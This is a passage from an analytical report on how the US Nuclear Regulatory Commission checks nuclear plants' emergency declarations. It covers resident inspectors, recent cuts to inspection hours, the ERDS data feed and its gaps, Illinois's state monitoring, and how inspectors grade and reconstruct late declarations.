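The third case is a leak that the operator calls minor. Suppose staff estimate that 15 gallons of coolant are escaping each minute and believe they know the source. The reactor may still be running normally. If staff are right, the licensee has no emergency to report, because the leak is below the generic level of 25 gallons a minute. But the lower level for untraced leakage, which can be 10 gallons a minute, applies if they are wrong about the source.

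In this case, the resident's daily routine matters more than the event checklist. An inspector who reads the log and visits the control room every morning has a good chance of hearing about the leak and can ask how staff traced it. The answer may be an engineering judgement that the inspector cannot easily test alone, though specialists at the regional office can help. The risk is that the label "minor" sounds reasonable, and an inspector with a full day's work has little reason to investigate further.

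Residents have missed serious damage of this kind before. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though the NRC had kept residents at every operating site for two decades. Bradley Crowell, one of the NRC's five commissioners, cites this damage in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* as one piece of evidence that individual licensees can still perform badly in a mature industry.

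### Inspectors who grow close to the plant

A common objection to stationing inspectors at a plant is that they may become too friendly with its staff. They work beside the same people for years, often live in the same town, and rely on them to explain what is going on. Even an inspector who isn't corrupt may not look hard at a shift manager's next explanation after hearing many honest ones, and may come to see a fault as normal if it has been there since the inspector arrived.

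The NRC tries to prevent this with rules on residents' social lives and length of stay. It discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a licensee, so an inspector who is hostile to the licensee also fails to meet the standard.

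The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit from seven years to ten (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*) because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. The old limit forced inspectors to relocate at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The commissioners also widened the pool of applicants and approved up to three years of full-time remote work for residents at the end of a tour.

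It is hard for an inspector to stay independent of neighbours for ten years. But a long-serving inspector knows the plant's instruments and routines better than a newcomer, and vacancies reduce how much the NRC can check. The NRC reported that seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years. The extension is defensible if it fills those posts, but it weakens the main safeguard against inspectors growing too close to plant staff, and the commissioners justified it only on staffing grounds.

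Time at other sites can partly make up for this. At nuclear fuel facilities, the NRC (2026) requires each resident to spend at least one week a year inspecting elsewhere. In its power-reactor programme, the agency's measure of "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience" was red, the worst rating, in 2025. The NRC blamed the government shutdown late that year and expected the rating to recover in 2026. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, has investigated inconsistent guidance on residents' tours and objectivity.

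### The reductions of 2025 and 2026

The September 2025 revision of Procedure 71153 also cut the hours for following up events. The new budget is 45 hours for a site with one reactor, 55 for two and 60 for three, including time to review the licensee's written reports. The NRC told inspectors not to use the procedure to reinspect events they had already covered under another procedure. The cut in hours probably does little to weaken the check during a serious emergency, because the budget is an estimate and the actual hours can vary with the number and complexity of events, down to none at a plant that has no events.

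In February 2026 Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed a much larger change, a 38 per cent cut to the routine inspection that every plant receives (King 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, SECY-26-0014). The proposal followed the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to identify improvements to its oversight, and a 2025 executive order from President Trump directing it to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees. The figures below are hours a year at a typical site and include visiting specialists as well as residents.

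| Inspection area | Existing hours | Proposed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Performance indicators, problem correction and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

Each site keeps at least two residents under the plan, so the chance that one is there on a weekday morning should stay much the same. Their work changes more, because the procedures they normally carry out take a net 232 fewer hours a year. King expected residents to spend 40 to 80 of those hours on engineering inspections and another 60 on areas such as emergency preparedness, security and operator training. The rest would go to extra duties, including inspections after events and covering vacant posts.

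Some of the cuts affect the NRC's ability to judge a declaration. It now inspects changes to emergency action levels every two years instead of every year. Inspectors no longer have to complete separate control-room observations each quarter, on the grounds that residents already watch operators during other work. The proposal also reduced the hours for reviewing corrosion by boric acid, a chemical in reactor coolant that damaged Davis-Besse.

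Residents also have less time to watch the licensee practise. Every two years, visiting NRC inspectors evaluate a full emergency exercise at each plant. In the year between, residents do their own review under Procedure 71114.06, which the NRC (2026) revised with effect from 1 July. They have 5 to 7 hours in total to observe three activities, such as drills or tests of emergency equipment. Where possible, they choose activities that include classifying an emergency and notifying the authorities.

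Residents also watch the licensee critique its own performance afterwards, and if it overlooks a weakness that the inspector saw, the inspector assesses that failure too. They should avoid drills that the licensee runs for outside observers, since staff may behave differently or get coaching during them. That is a good rule, but an inspector who watches three activities in two years still sees only a small sample of the people who might have to declare an emergency.

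The commissioners approved the proposal with changes on 25 March 2026. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera 2026) records that they kept a team inspection of how licensees find and fix problems, which King had wanted to merge into the residents' work. The team now comes every three years, has two fewer members and looks only at the licensee's corrective action programme. The commissioners also cut the new engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years, and ordered training for residents who take on work that specialists used to do.

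In the slides *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy put the engineering inspection at about 58 hours a year instead of 175, and add 35 hours a year for the corrective-action team. If nothing else changed, a typical site's total would fall by roughly 42 per cent, to about 1,163 hours. However, they describe the engineering hours saved as available for more important oversight, so some may be used elsewhere.

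The case for the cuts is that plants have become safer while inspection hours stayed roughly the same. King reported that the yearly number of events that could have led towards core damage had fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Reactor shutdowns that can challenge safety systems had fallen by about half, and inspectors were finding far fewer serious failures. *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argued that this improvement warranted less oversight and that the NRC could cut back without compromising safety. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* added that several kinds of inspection took many hours and found very little.

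Crowell approved most of the proposal but called its account of the hours somewhat misleading, since they had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. Crowell also recalled that before Three Mile Island the NRC had been preoccupied with licensing new plants and neglected the ones already running. The agency was again turning towards new reactors, and Crowell feared the same thing would happen. Crowell wanted inspectors from outside the site to keep reviewing each licensee's corrective action programme because they would be more objective.

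Marzano also approved most of the changes in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), but worried about the extra burden on residents. He pointed out that the NRC would rely more on licensees to find their own failures. Crowell and Marzano both supported an engineering inspection every year, but the final decision went against them. King's paper itself listed the risk that inspectors would be slower to notice early signs of declining safety.

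Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised related changes to security inspections in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*. He objected that plant managers would run the mock attacks themselves while the NRC passively observed.

The supporters' figures are good evidence that equipment and operations have improved. They are weaker evidence about how plants declare emergencies, because a plant can have fewer shutdowns and still be slow to declare one. King justified less frequent emergency-preparedness inspections partly by the lack of significant problems found in those areas. That is a fair reason to start cutting inspections, but a lack of findings becomes less informative as inspections grow rarer, because inspectors who check less often will find fewer problems.

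GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 study by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The losses matter to resident inspectors because they rely on specialists elsewhere in the agency when they need to challenge an operator's technical judgement.

In the same month the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the ranking members of the subcommittees that oversee the agency's funding. They questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of its many reforms, including the new inspection programme. Most of the letter's specific criticism concerned radiation limits, and it contained no evidence that the inspection cuts had already reduced safety. But Murray and Kaptur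 also asked what drop in performance would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed. In March the commissioners had allowed for more inspection after "a significant decline in safety performance", without setting a threshold.

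## The real-time data feed from plants to the NRC

Resident inspectors are away from their plants for most of the week, but the NRC can still see part of what is happening inside a reactor through its data link, the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS). ERDS is a good check on an emergency that the licensee has already declared to be serious, but a poor check on whether the licensee should have declared an emergency at all.

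### From telephone calls to a data link

During the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had to get its readings by telephone. The NRC writes in its guide to ERDS that routine readings took too long to pass on, contained too many errors and were hard to keep up to date. Checking a doubtful number took experts' time, and a wrong one could lead them to investigate a problem that didn't exist. At worst, the agency might give bad advice to the officials deciding whether to evacuate people.

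In December 1979 President Carter told the NRC to consider whether control rooms needed a federal presence, either observers or continued computer monitoring, according to an NRC (1980) letter to operating plants. The agency hired Sandia Laboratories to study a "Nuclear Data Link" that would send plant data to its headquarters. In June 1980 the NRC chairman wrote to the White House budget office, which had asked for a plan for full-time monitoring. Congress also wanted a report, and the NRC issued its *Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Reactor Data* (1980) in September. By 1981 the NRC staff had asked NASA and the Research Triangle Institute to review Sandia's design and were asking the commissioners for further guidance.

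The NRC eventually abandoned the Nuclear Data Link and turned to a more modest system. In July 1984, Duke Power sent it 69 readings from the McGuire plant by a kind of electronic mail. Commonwealth Edison sent 60 from its LaSalle plant in August 1985, and the NRC later received 65 during an exercise at Zion. Jolicoeur's *Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) Implementation*, the NRC's 1991 guidance, reports that the agency's response teams worked faster in these trials and were better at predicting what would happen next. The teams also stopped asking licensees for individual numbers and instead asked about the state of the plant and what staff planned to do.

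The NRC's *Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Emergency Response Data System* describes a House hearing in August 1986 on a bill to establish the system, where the agency's witnesses said it would remove a source of error. The same year, the NRC surveyed 59 sites to find out which readings their computers could supply. According to Jolicoeur, the computers could supply an average of about 93 per cent of the readings on the NRC's list for pressurised-water reactors and 79 per cent for boiling-water reactors. The agency let plants report missing readings by telephone instead of making them install new instruments.

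The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) invited the remaining licensees to join voluntarily. It estimated the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 per reactor if no new hardware was needed. In 1991 the NRC required every operating power reactor to participate except Big Rock Point, which was exempt because it could not collect enough data to take part effectively.

Carter's question had been whether the government should watch reactors all the time. The system that the NRC built is for emergencies only.

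### What a plant sends

The required readings depend on the reactor type. In a pressurised-water reactor, the coolant stays liquid and boils a separate supply of water in steam generators, while a boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel.

| Group | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor and coolant | Power, pressure, temperatures, flows and water levels | Power, pressure, water level and feedwater flow |
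| Steam generators | Levels, pressures and feedwater flows | None |
| Emergency cooling | Injection flows and the level of the borated-water tank | Injection and spray flows and the level of the storage tank |
| Containment | Pressure, temperature, hydrogen and sump levels | The same, plus oxygen and the temperature and level of the suppression pool |
| Radiation | Coolant, containment, condenser gases, plant processes and releases | The same |
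| Weather | Wind speed, wind direction and atmospheric stability | The same |

The list has 30 kinds of reading for a pressurised-water reactor and 23 for a boiling-water reactor. The AP1000, a newer pressurised-water design, has 29, including the levels, flows and temperatures of its passive cooling system. One kind of reading can produce several data points, such as one for each steam generator. Licensees can propose extra readings they think would help the NRC.

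A plant sends a new set of readings through the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) at least once a minute. Each reading has a quality flag, which can mark it as good, suspect, bad, unknown, in alarm or entered by hand. This lets the NRC's experts discount a failing sensor without telephoning the control room. But the flags and the software that extracts the readings both come from the licensee's side, and the NRC sees the same values, with the same time stamps, as the plant's own emergency team. ERDS therefore protects the agency from a misheard number or a misleading verbal account, but it does not measure plant conditions independently, so a broken gauge that misleads the control room can mislead the NRC too.

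NRC staff can see the data at the agency's headquarters, regional response centres and training centre. A state within about 10 miles of a plant can also get access if it signs an agreement with the NRC. Its officials then use a web page that shows only the plants whose emergency planning zones extend into the state. The NRC offers this access partly so that state officials and its own staff work from the same numbers.

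The NRC tests the link with every plant each quarter. Its *Final Supporting Statement for Emergency Response Data System*, a paperwork filing from about 2014, estimated 416 test responses a year and only seven activations in real emergencies. The tests show that the connection works, but they don't show whether a busy crew will remember to switch it on in an emergency.

### When the licensee must switch it on

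The NRC's end of the link runs all the time, but according to the guide, only the plant can open the connection. The licensee has up to an hour to open it after declaring an Alert or a higher class, and doesn't have to send readings from before that moment. In 1989 the NRC said it would like earlier readings from any plant able to send them, but would not require them.

The NRC can therefore use the required feed to check whether a declared class is high enough. If a licensee has declared only an Alert, and ERDS then shows the core overheating and radiation rising inside the containment building, the NRC has grounds to ask for a higher class.

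The NRC cannot use the feed to catch a licensee that misses its first declaration, or one that declares an Unusual Event when it should have declared an Alert, because the licensee doesn't have to switch the feed on until it has declared an Alert or higher. If 2013 was typical, the rule requires the feed in about one in ten declared emergencies.

ERDS is also a weak test of whether a declaration was late. A licensee that used all the time allowed would activate it 75 minutes after the first indications of an Alert, so the NRC would receive no readings from the period when the licensee was deciding what to declare. The plant's own recorders should have those readings, but the NRC normally examines them after the event.

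This was deliberate. The NRC designed ERDS to help it monitor the licensee's advice on protecting the public, and minor events rarely call for such advice. But ERDS has a weakness as a check on self-classification, because the licensee decides when the check begins.

### What the readings could confirm

Even when the link is on, the NRC can check an emergency action level only if one of the readings reflects it. Whether one does depends on the kind of event, as four examples show.

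| Event | Relevant readings | What the NRC could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant leak | Makeup flow, water levels, sump levels and radiation | That the plant is losing coolant, and roughly how fast |
| Loss of power | None directly, though flows drop when pumps stop | That pumps have stopped, but not how many power sources are left |
| Fire | None | At most, damage to equipment that affects a listed reading |
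| Security threat | None | At most, damage to equipment that affects a listed reading |

The data feed is most useful for checking the coolant leak. In a pressurised-water reactor, staff pump in water to replace what escapes, so a higher makeup flow with a steady water level shows roughly how large the leak is. If the sump in the containment building is filling, the leaked water is probably collecting there. But the action level also depends on whether staff have traced the leak, which no instrument measures.

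Small leaks may also be hard to see in the feed, because the NRC tells licensees to choose the instrument with the widest range, even if it is less accurate near normal conditions. For containment pressure, it prefers a gauge that reads up to 100 pounds per square inch to one that stops at 5. That is the right choice for a severe accident, but it makes the feed less useful for the minor events that plants usually declare.

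The gap for electrical power is more surprising, since losing power is one of the main routes to a serious accident. Under the generic levels, the emergency class depends on how many sources of alternating current are left, but the ERDS list includes neither voltages nor circuit breaker positions, so the NRC would have to ask the plant which sources it still has. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 14, 2025* (2025) describes a plant that ended an Unusual Event two days later, after it had regained all its outside power. The licensee reported this by telephone and email, though an Unusual Event doesn't require ERDS anyway.

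The NRC depends on people at the site to report a fire. Nuclear News' *NRC begins special inspection at Constellation's Quad Cities plant* (2025) reports that Quad Cities, in Illinois, declared an Unusual Event in May 2025 because of a brief battery fire. A remote observer with only the readings on the ERDS list might have noticed if the battery had stopped working, but none of those readings would have shown that it was burning. An armed intruder could be even harder to detect from these readings, at least until something broke.

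### Plants that transmit all the time

The NRC encourages licensees to transmit around the clock, so that staff don't have to remember to switch ERDS on in an emergency. It doesn't say how many plants transmit continuously, and its guide does not provide for anyone to watch the data outside emergencies. Staff on duty in the agency's operations centre are there mainly to receive calls. Lochbaum (2017) reported in *Like Bonnie Tyler, NRC is Holding Out for a HERO*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the centre had fewer qualified people on duty than the NRC's procedures required.

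The data can be useful even if nobody watches it live. The NRC's system stores the readings it receives, so a plant that transmits continuously gives the agency a record from before any declaration, kept where the company can't alter it. An inspector who suspected a missed declaration could compare this record with the control-room log. For events that the readings reflect, this would close the biggest gap in the required feed.

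Continuous transmission is voluntary. A licensee that worries about being second-guessed has a reason not to volunteer, and that licensee may be the one the NRC most needs to check.

### Illinois's own monitoring

The Illinois General Assembly's *420 ILCS 5/8* requires the owner of every power reactor in Illinois to send the state all the signals that "initiate Emergency Action Level Declarations", 24 hours a day and at the owner's expense. Owners of reactors that already had licences had to comply by March 1985, six years before the NRC made ERDS compulsory. The legislature kept the requirement in the version of the law that took effect in June 2026.

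The Illinois Emergency Management Agency's *Status Signals for Nuclear Power Reactors* applies the duty even when a reactor has no fuel, but makes exceptions for computer outages. An owner may deliberately degrade the state's access only if the owner has no other way to protect public health and safety.

IEMA's *Remote Monitoring of Nuclear Power Plants in Illinois* describes how the state agency receives more than 1,000 readings a minute from each of 11 reactors, including the breaker positions missing from the ERDS list. Software analyses the data and alerts on-call staff to anything unusual, so nobody has to watch the readings overnight. Illinois also takes its own measurements, independent of the operator's gauges. It samples the gases leaving each plant's stacks and has 16 gamma-radiation detectors around each site, about two to five miles away.

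The Illinois system shows that a state can make operators supply a continuous feed and can monitor it without a large team. It is less clear whether the feed catches undeclared emergencies. IEMA cites no emergency that its software detected before the operator declared it, but there may have been few to detect. Illinois has roughly a tenth of the country's reactors, so its proportional share of the 13 late or missing declarations that the NRC found between 2000 and 2009 would be one or two.

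An event at the Byron plant in January 2012 shows the system's limits. After a power loss, staff cooled one reactor by releasing steam that contained a little tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. Shaw Local (2012) reported that the state sent people to collect samples around the plant to verify the tritium level. The steam had escaped through relief valves, but the state's automatic samplers are on the stacks and measure other substances.

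The second event is more troubling because staff concealed it. In March 2023, during a refuelling outage at Quad Cities, workers left about 177 valves open and water drained out of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station* (2025), the vessel lost at least 1,200 gallons in about six minutes and the water level fell by five or six inches. Staff did not record this in the operating log, and a senior operator blamed the spilled water on broken hoses. The NRC found out eight days later, when its inspectors followed up on information they had obtained at the site.

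None of the six apparent violations the NRC identified was a failure to declare an emergency, and the NRC rated the drain-down as having very low safety significance. But the event tested whether remote data would expose something that staff had hidden. Unless the link was down, the state's computers should have been receiving data from the reactor, yet the NRC credits its own inspectors with the discovery. A half-foot drop in level during an outage may look like a planned change. Telling the difference requires knowing what the plant was supposed to be doing at the time, and the inspectors on site were better placed to find that out.

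### Whether to make a continuous feed compulsory

The main argument for a compulsory feed is that the NRC would receive data without waiting for the licensee to declare an emergency. Software could compare the readings with the action levels and warn the agency when a plant appeared to have met one. The agency would then remind a crew that had overlooked a level, and a crew reluctant to declare would know that the NRC had the same readings.

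False alarms are a serious objection. Sensors fail, and tests and repairs produce odd readings. With more than 90 reactors in operation, one false alarm per reactor per month would mean about three a day. Each could lead to a phone call to a control room, and the NRC does not let even its own inspectors interrupt operators without good reason. Software could filter out many false alarms by waiting for several readings to agree, but that would also delay real warnings.

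After the 2011 Fukushima accident, NRC staff considered requiring a permanent ring of radiation detectors around each plant. The NRC's *Evaluation of Real-Time Radiation Monitoring* rejected the requirement. It calculated that 16 detectors in a circle a mile from the reactor would be about 628 metres apart, so a radioactive plume, which might be only 236 metres wide on a calm night, could pass between two of them. Staff also feared that people who saw the readings online would flee unnecessarily and block the roads for those in greater danger.

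These objections are persuasive against radiation detectors and public websites but weak against a private feed of plant data. One of the NRC staff's arguments even supports such a feed. The staff pointed out that radiation detectors outside the plant react only once a release has begun, whereas readings from the reactor can show core damage beforehand.

Blurred responsibility is harder to deal with. If the NRC were always watching, a hesitant shift manager might take its silence as agreement. After a disaster, the company could point out that the NRC had seen the same data and done nothing. A rule that the NRC's silence is never approval would probably settle the legal question, but not how a tired manager interprets that silence during an emergency. The NRC may also have its own reasons for caution, since a stored record of an emergency that nobody looked at would be very embarrassing.

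Sending data continuously should add little to the cost of the existing system, because the equipment is already there. The NRC estimated that this system cost the industry about $288,000 a year, nearly four-fifths of it for the quarterly tests, and cost the agency another $333,000, which it recovers through licensee fees. The main expense would be staff to watch the data. Keeping one desk occupied around the clock takes more than four full-time staff even before allowing for holidays and sickness, and the NRC has recently lost hundreds of employees. Using software and on-call staff, as Illinois does, is the obvious way to limit that expense.

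An always-open link would also give hackers more time to attack it, and a central store of live data from every reactor would be an attractive target. The present design reduces the danger to the plants themselves because the link is encrypted, the NRC cannot open a connection into a plant, and licensees must isolate any safety system that ERDS communicates with. Some risk remains, but the NRC presumably considers it acceptable, since it already encourages plants to transmit continuously.

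On balance, the case for requiring plants to transmit the data and for storing it is strong, because this would preserve the readings from before a declaration at little extra cost. The case for live monitoring is weaker while the false-alarm rate is unknown. Illinois's experience with its own software would be the natural place to look for that rate. Either requirement would work better with a longer list of readings. Adding breaker positions would let the NRC check the action levels for loss of power, but it would still need someone at the plant to report most fires and security threats.

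## Review after an event, and scoring in drills

A licensee doesn't have to send the NRC any readings from before it declared an emergency, so the best evidence of how it made the decision is usually in the plant's records. Inspectors later use those records to work out what the licensee should have declared, and when. The NRC also evaluates how licensees classify simulated emergencies in drills, where it knows the correct classification in advance.

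### Reconstructing a classification

To judge a declaration, an inspector needs to know when the indications first reached someone qualified to assess them and when the licensee declared the emergency. No single record gives both times.

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm printouts | When a reading crossed its alarm setting | They don't show whether anyone noticed |
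| Sequence-of-events recorder | The order in which breakers and relays switched, often to a fraction of a second | It covers only the equipment connected to it |
| Stored computer data | How pressures, levels and temperatures changed | A faulty gauge leaves a faulty record |
| Control-room log | What staff wrote down, including the time of declaration | Staff may write entries later, from memory |
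| Telephone records and notification forms | When the licensee told the state, the county and the NRC, and what it told them | They don't show when the licensee made up its mind |
| Interviews | What people knew and why they waited | Memories fade, and witnesses may protect themselves |

The clocks on these devices may disagree, which matters when five minutes are in dispute. After a security event, inspectors also use alarm-station logs and video footage. When staff may have made errors, the NRC has inspectors check records of working hours for signs of fatigue.

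After establishing the timeline, the inspector applies the plant's action levels as the shift manager should have done. This is fairly simple for a loss of power, because the breakers leave an exact record. It is much harder for a level that depends on judgement, such as whether staff had control of the reactor from the backup panels, because the inspector has to rely mostly on what people remember thinking.

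The size of the review depends largely on how dangerous the event was. For a serious event, the NRC can send a special inspection, an augmented inspection team or, for the most serious events, an incident investigation team. Within four to eight hours of receiving the relevant information, its analysts may produce a first estimate of how close the plant came to core damage, although some of the criteria for sending a team don't use probabilities. If a licensee fails to declare a minor emergency, the event may have put the core in very little danger. The resident inspectors would then probably have to prove the failure within their ordinary budget of 45 to 60 hours a year for following up events.

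### Written and withdrawn reports

A plant first reports an event by telephone. Section 50.73 of the NRC's regulations also requires a written licensee event report, generally within 60 days, for certain listed events. Declaring an emergency is not itself on the list, so a plant could declare one for a short fire that damaged nothing important and not have to file a written report.

When the NRC does receive a report, inspectors check that it is accurate and complete and that the licensee's remedies suit the problem. They review the most important reports first and should finish each review within a year, unless an investigation requires more time. That is soon enough to correct a bad procedure, but it may be too late to establish from witnesses exactly when a call came in.

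Licensees can also withdraw a notification if they conclude that the event wasn't reportable. This is sometimes justified, such as when a test shows that the detector behind a fire alarm was broken. But a licensee could also report an event to meet the deadline, then withdraw the notification to remove the event from its record.

The NRC requires inspectors to review a cancelled written report together with the letter cancelling it. For a withdrawn telephone notification, they look into the reasons "when appropriate". Emergencies first reach the NRC by telephone, so the weaker check is the one that matters most for declarations. An inspector with little time could ask whether the licensee had new evidence or only a new reading of the rule. New evidence is easy to test, while a new reading that favours the licensee deserves more suspicion. Treating every withdrawal as suspect would be a mistake,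 though, because licensees would then wait until they were certain before they called.

### Emergencies that nobody noticed at the time

Sometimes a licensee finds out that it had an emergency only after the emergency has ended. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2026), the guidance for grading preparedness failures, describes a case in which staff misread one of the plant's operating limits and put the reactor into the required condition six hours late. Missing that limit was an Unusual Event under the plant's action levels, but nobody realised this until the reactor was already in that condition.

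NUREG-1022, the NRC's guide to event reporting, does not require a formal declaration if the conditions for an emergency class no longer exist when the licensee discovers them. The licensee should instead notify the NRC within one hour of the discovery. However, if staff feel a brief earthquake as it happens, they declare an emergency even though the shaking has stopped.

The rule is sensible, since a declaration would call people to response centres when there is no emergency to deal with. The NRC can still grade the original failure to declare, and it may add a second finding if the licensee identifies a missed declaration but doesn't report it within the hour.

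The weakness is that the hour for reporting begins when the licensee itself discovers a missed emergency. A company that reviews its records carefully will therefore find, and have to report, more missed emergencies than one that rarely looks.

### The proposal to change non-emergency reporting

The NRC can also discover a missed emergency from a report about something else. If a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, the licensee normally has to call the NRC within four hours, whether or not it declared an emergency, and the NRC can then ask what caused the shutdown. These non-emergency reports may soon change.

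In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations (docket NRC-2025-1138) as part of its response to Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to modernise them. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026), the proposal's aims include updating the requirements for reporting non-emergency events and reducing routine reporting and record-keeping.

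The industry group NEI petitioned the NRC in August 2018 to remove the non-emergency notifications from section 50.72. According to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021), the agency agreed three years later to consider the issues in its rulemaking. "Updating" a requirement could mean anything from clarifying its wording to removing it, as NEI requested, and the effect on verification would depend on which change the NRC made.

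The case for fewer calls is that many concern events already under control. Resident inspectors often hear about such events anyway, a written report follows in many cases, and each call takes up the time of staff still dealing with the plant. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the overall revision would maintain strong safety margins while removing "unnecessary constraints".

The counterargument is that these calls don't depend on the licensee recognising an emergency. A shift manager who misjudges an emergency action level will still know that the reactor has shut down, and will report it. Without the call, the NRC might have to wait for a resident inspector to notice the shutdown. A licensee determined to hide an event could also choose not to call, but an automatic shutdown is much harder to hide than a doubtful classification.

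It would therefore be reasonable to drop calls that are unlikely to reveal a missed emergency, such as notice of a planned news release, and keep those about shutdowns and damaged safety barriers. The public had 30 days to comment after the proposal appeared in the Federal Register. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order, so the September proposal was still pending then.

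### How the NRC grades a failure

Inspectors document a failure by the licensee as a finding, which the NRC colours green, white, yellow or red in rising order of significance. For a failure during a real emergency, the colour depends mainly on how serious the emergency was. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2015) set out the following colours for failures in the most important emergency tasks, including classification.

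| Class the licensee should have declared | Colour of the finding |
|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Green |
| Alert | White |
| Site Area Emergency | Yellow |
| General Emergency | Red |

The 2026 edition still bases the grade on the class that the licensee should have declared. Otherwise, a licensee that called a Site Area Emergency an Alert would get a lighter grade because of its own mistake. Inspectors must also consider every relevant mitigating factor and discuss any possible finding above green with NRC headquarters. That should make grades more consistent between regions, but it also gives the agency more opportunities to choose green.

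About nine in ten declared emergencies are Unusual Events, so most missed declarations would probably be rated green. All 13 late or missing declarations that the NRC found between 2000 and 2009 were for Unusual Events or Alerts, so none would have been rated worse than white on this scale.

Declaring too high a class in a real event is at least a green finding. It may be white if officials responded by telling people to shelter or closing schools early, and yellow if they evacuated the public. If the officials' response was clearly out of proportion, such as evacuating the whole zone because of an Alert, the NRC considers a green finding instead. A shift manager therefore risks a green finding for declaring an unnecessary Alert and a white one for missing a real Alert. For serious events the scale mostly favours declaring, though an unnecessary General Emergency that led officials to evacuate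 a county could lead to as serious a finding as a missed Site Area Emergency.

The NRC generally issues no finding for a delay that the allowance for urgent safety work covers. It may also treat an error as minor if the emergency staff caught it themselves and corrected it in time.

If a poor procedure or inadequate training caused the failure, inspectors grade that weakness separately and use whichever colour is worse. An action level so badly written that the plant would never declare a particular General Emergency can be a yellow finding, even if that emergency has never happened. The finding can be white if the plant would miss a Site Area Emergency, and it is green for the two lower classes. The NRC may reduce the grade if a backup indication would still let the licensee classify the event, but later. For example, a radiation monitor might have the wrong threshold, but a laboratory sample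 would eventually reveal the same release.

Some missed declarations aren't recorded as emergency-preparedness findings. In the example of the misread operating limit, staff would probably have classified the event correctly if they had understood the limit. If the NRC issues a finding for the misreading, it addresses the missed declaration in that same finding. This avoids punishing one mistake twice, but anyone who counts only emergency-preparedness findings will undercount missed declarations.

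The 2026 edition raised the maximum finding from white, in the 2015 edition, to yellow for a plant that can't do a task such as classification because of inadequate staffing or facilities. That makes sense because poor staffing was one cause of the earlier failures. The new edition also made several other grades more lenient. For instance, letting training lapse until nobody qualified was available for a key emergency role could be white in 2015 and is green now.

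A green finding goes into the licensee's programme for correcting problems and has little further effect. For a white or worse finding, the NRC uses its Action Matrix to decide how much extra oversight the plant gets. That normally means a supplemental inspection, in which the NRC checks whether the licensee has understood and fixed the cause. These inspections have three levels, and a single white finding usually leads to the lightest. The licensee pays for the inspectors' time and the finding is public, but the NRC does not normally fine a licensee for an honest mistake.

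### Mistakes, false statements and deliberate misconduct

The colours measure how much a failure mattered for safety but are a poor measure of honesty. A shift manager could miss an Alert by misreading a gauge or by ignoring it, and either could lead to the same white finding.

The NRC deals with dishonesty through other rules. Under Section 50.9 of its regulations, information that a licensee gives the NRC, or keeps because the NRC requires it, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. A licensee can break this rule by accident, for example by copying the wrong time onto a form. Section 50.5 covers deliberate misconduct, which includes knowingly giving the NRC false or incomplete information about something material. It applies to individual employees and contractors as well as the company. The NRC can fine the company and ban an individual from licensed work, and prosecutors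 may bring criminal charges.

A failure to make a required report also falls outside the colour system. The NRC handles it under what it calls traditional enforcement, which uses severity levels and allows for fines.

Because there are two systems, a lie about a minor event can still have serious consequences, as with the concealed drain-down at Quad Cities. The NRC rated the loss of water itself as having very low safety significance, so the cover-up would hardly have counted if colour had been the only measure.

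Proving that a delay was deliberate is much harder than proving that a declaration was late. A recorder can show that an alarm sounded at 02:06, but not that the shift manager understood it and decided to wait. Evidence of intent usually has to come from an altered record, a message or a colleague. The NRC will therefore tend to classify some deliberate delays as mistakes, so a low number of misconduct cases is only weak evidence that deliberate delays are rare.

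### A late Alert, worked through

In the invented tornado described earlier, the plant was down to one diesel generator as its only source of alternating current at 02:06. It met the action level for an Alert 15 minutes later, at 02:21. Suppose the shift manager did not declare the Alert until 02:45, five minutes before staff reconnected an outside line, and told the NRC that the crew had been busy keeping the diesel running.

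The inspector starts with the recorder, which shows the last outside line failing at 02:06 and no second source until 02:50. The alarm printout shows a matching alarm in the control room within seconds. These records leave little doubt about when the information was available or when the 15 minutes ended, and they show that the declaration was 24 minutes late.

The inspector then checks the explanation. The diesel's data show steady voltage and oil pressure from 02:10 onwards. Telephone records show the shift manager talking to the electricians from 02:24 to 02:40. In separate interviews, two electricians remember the shift manager asking several times how soon the line would be back, and a second senior operator remembers having nothing urgent to do.

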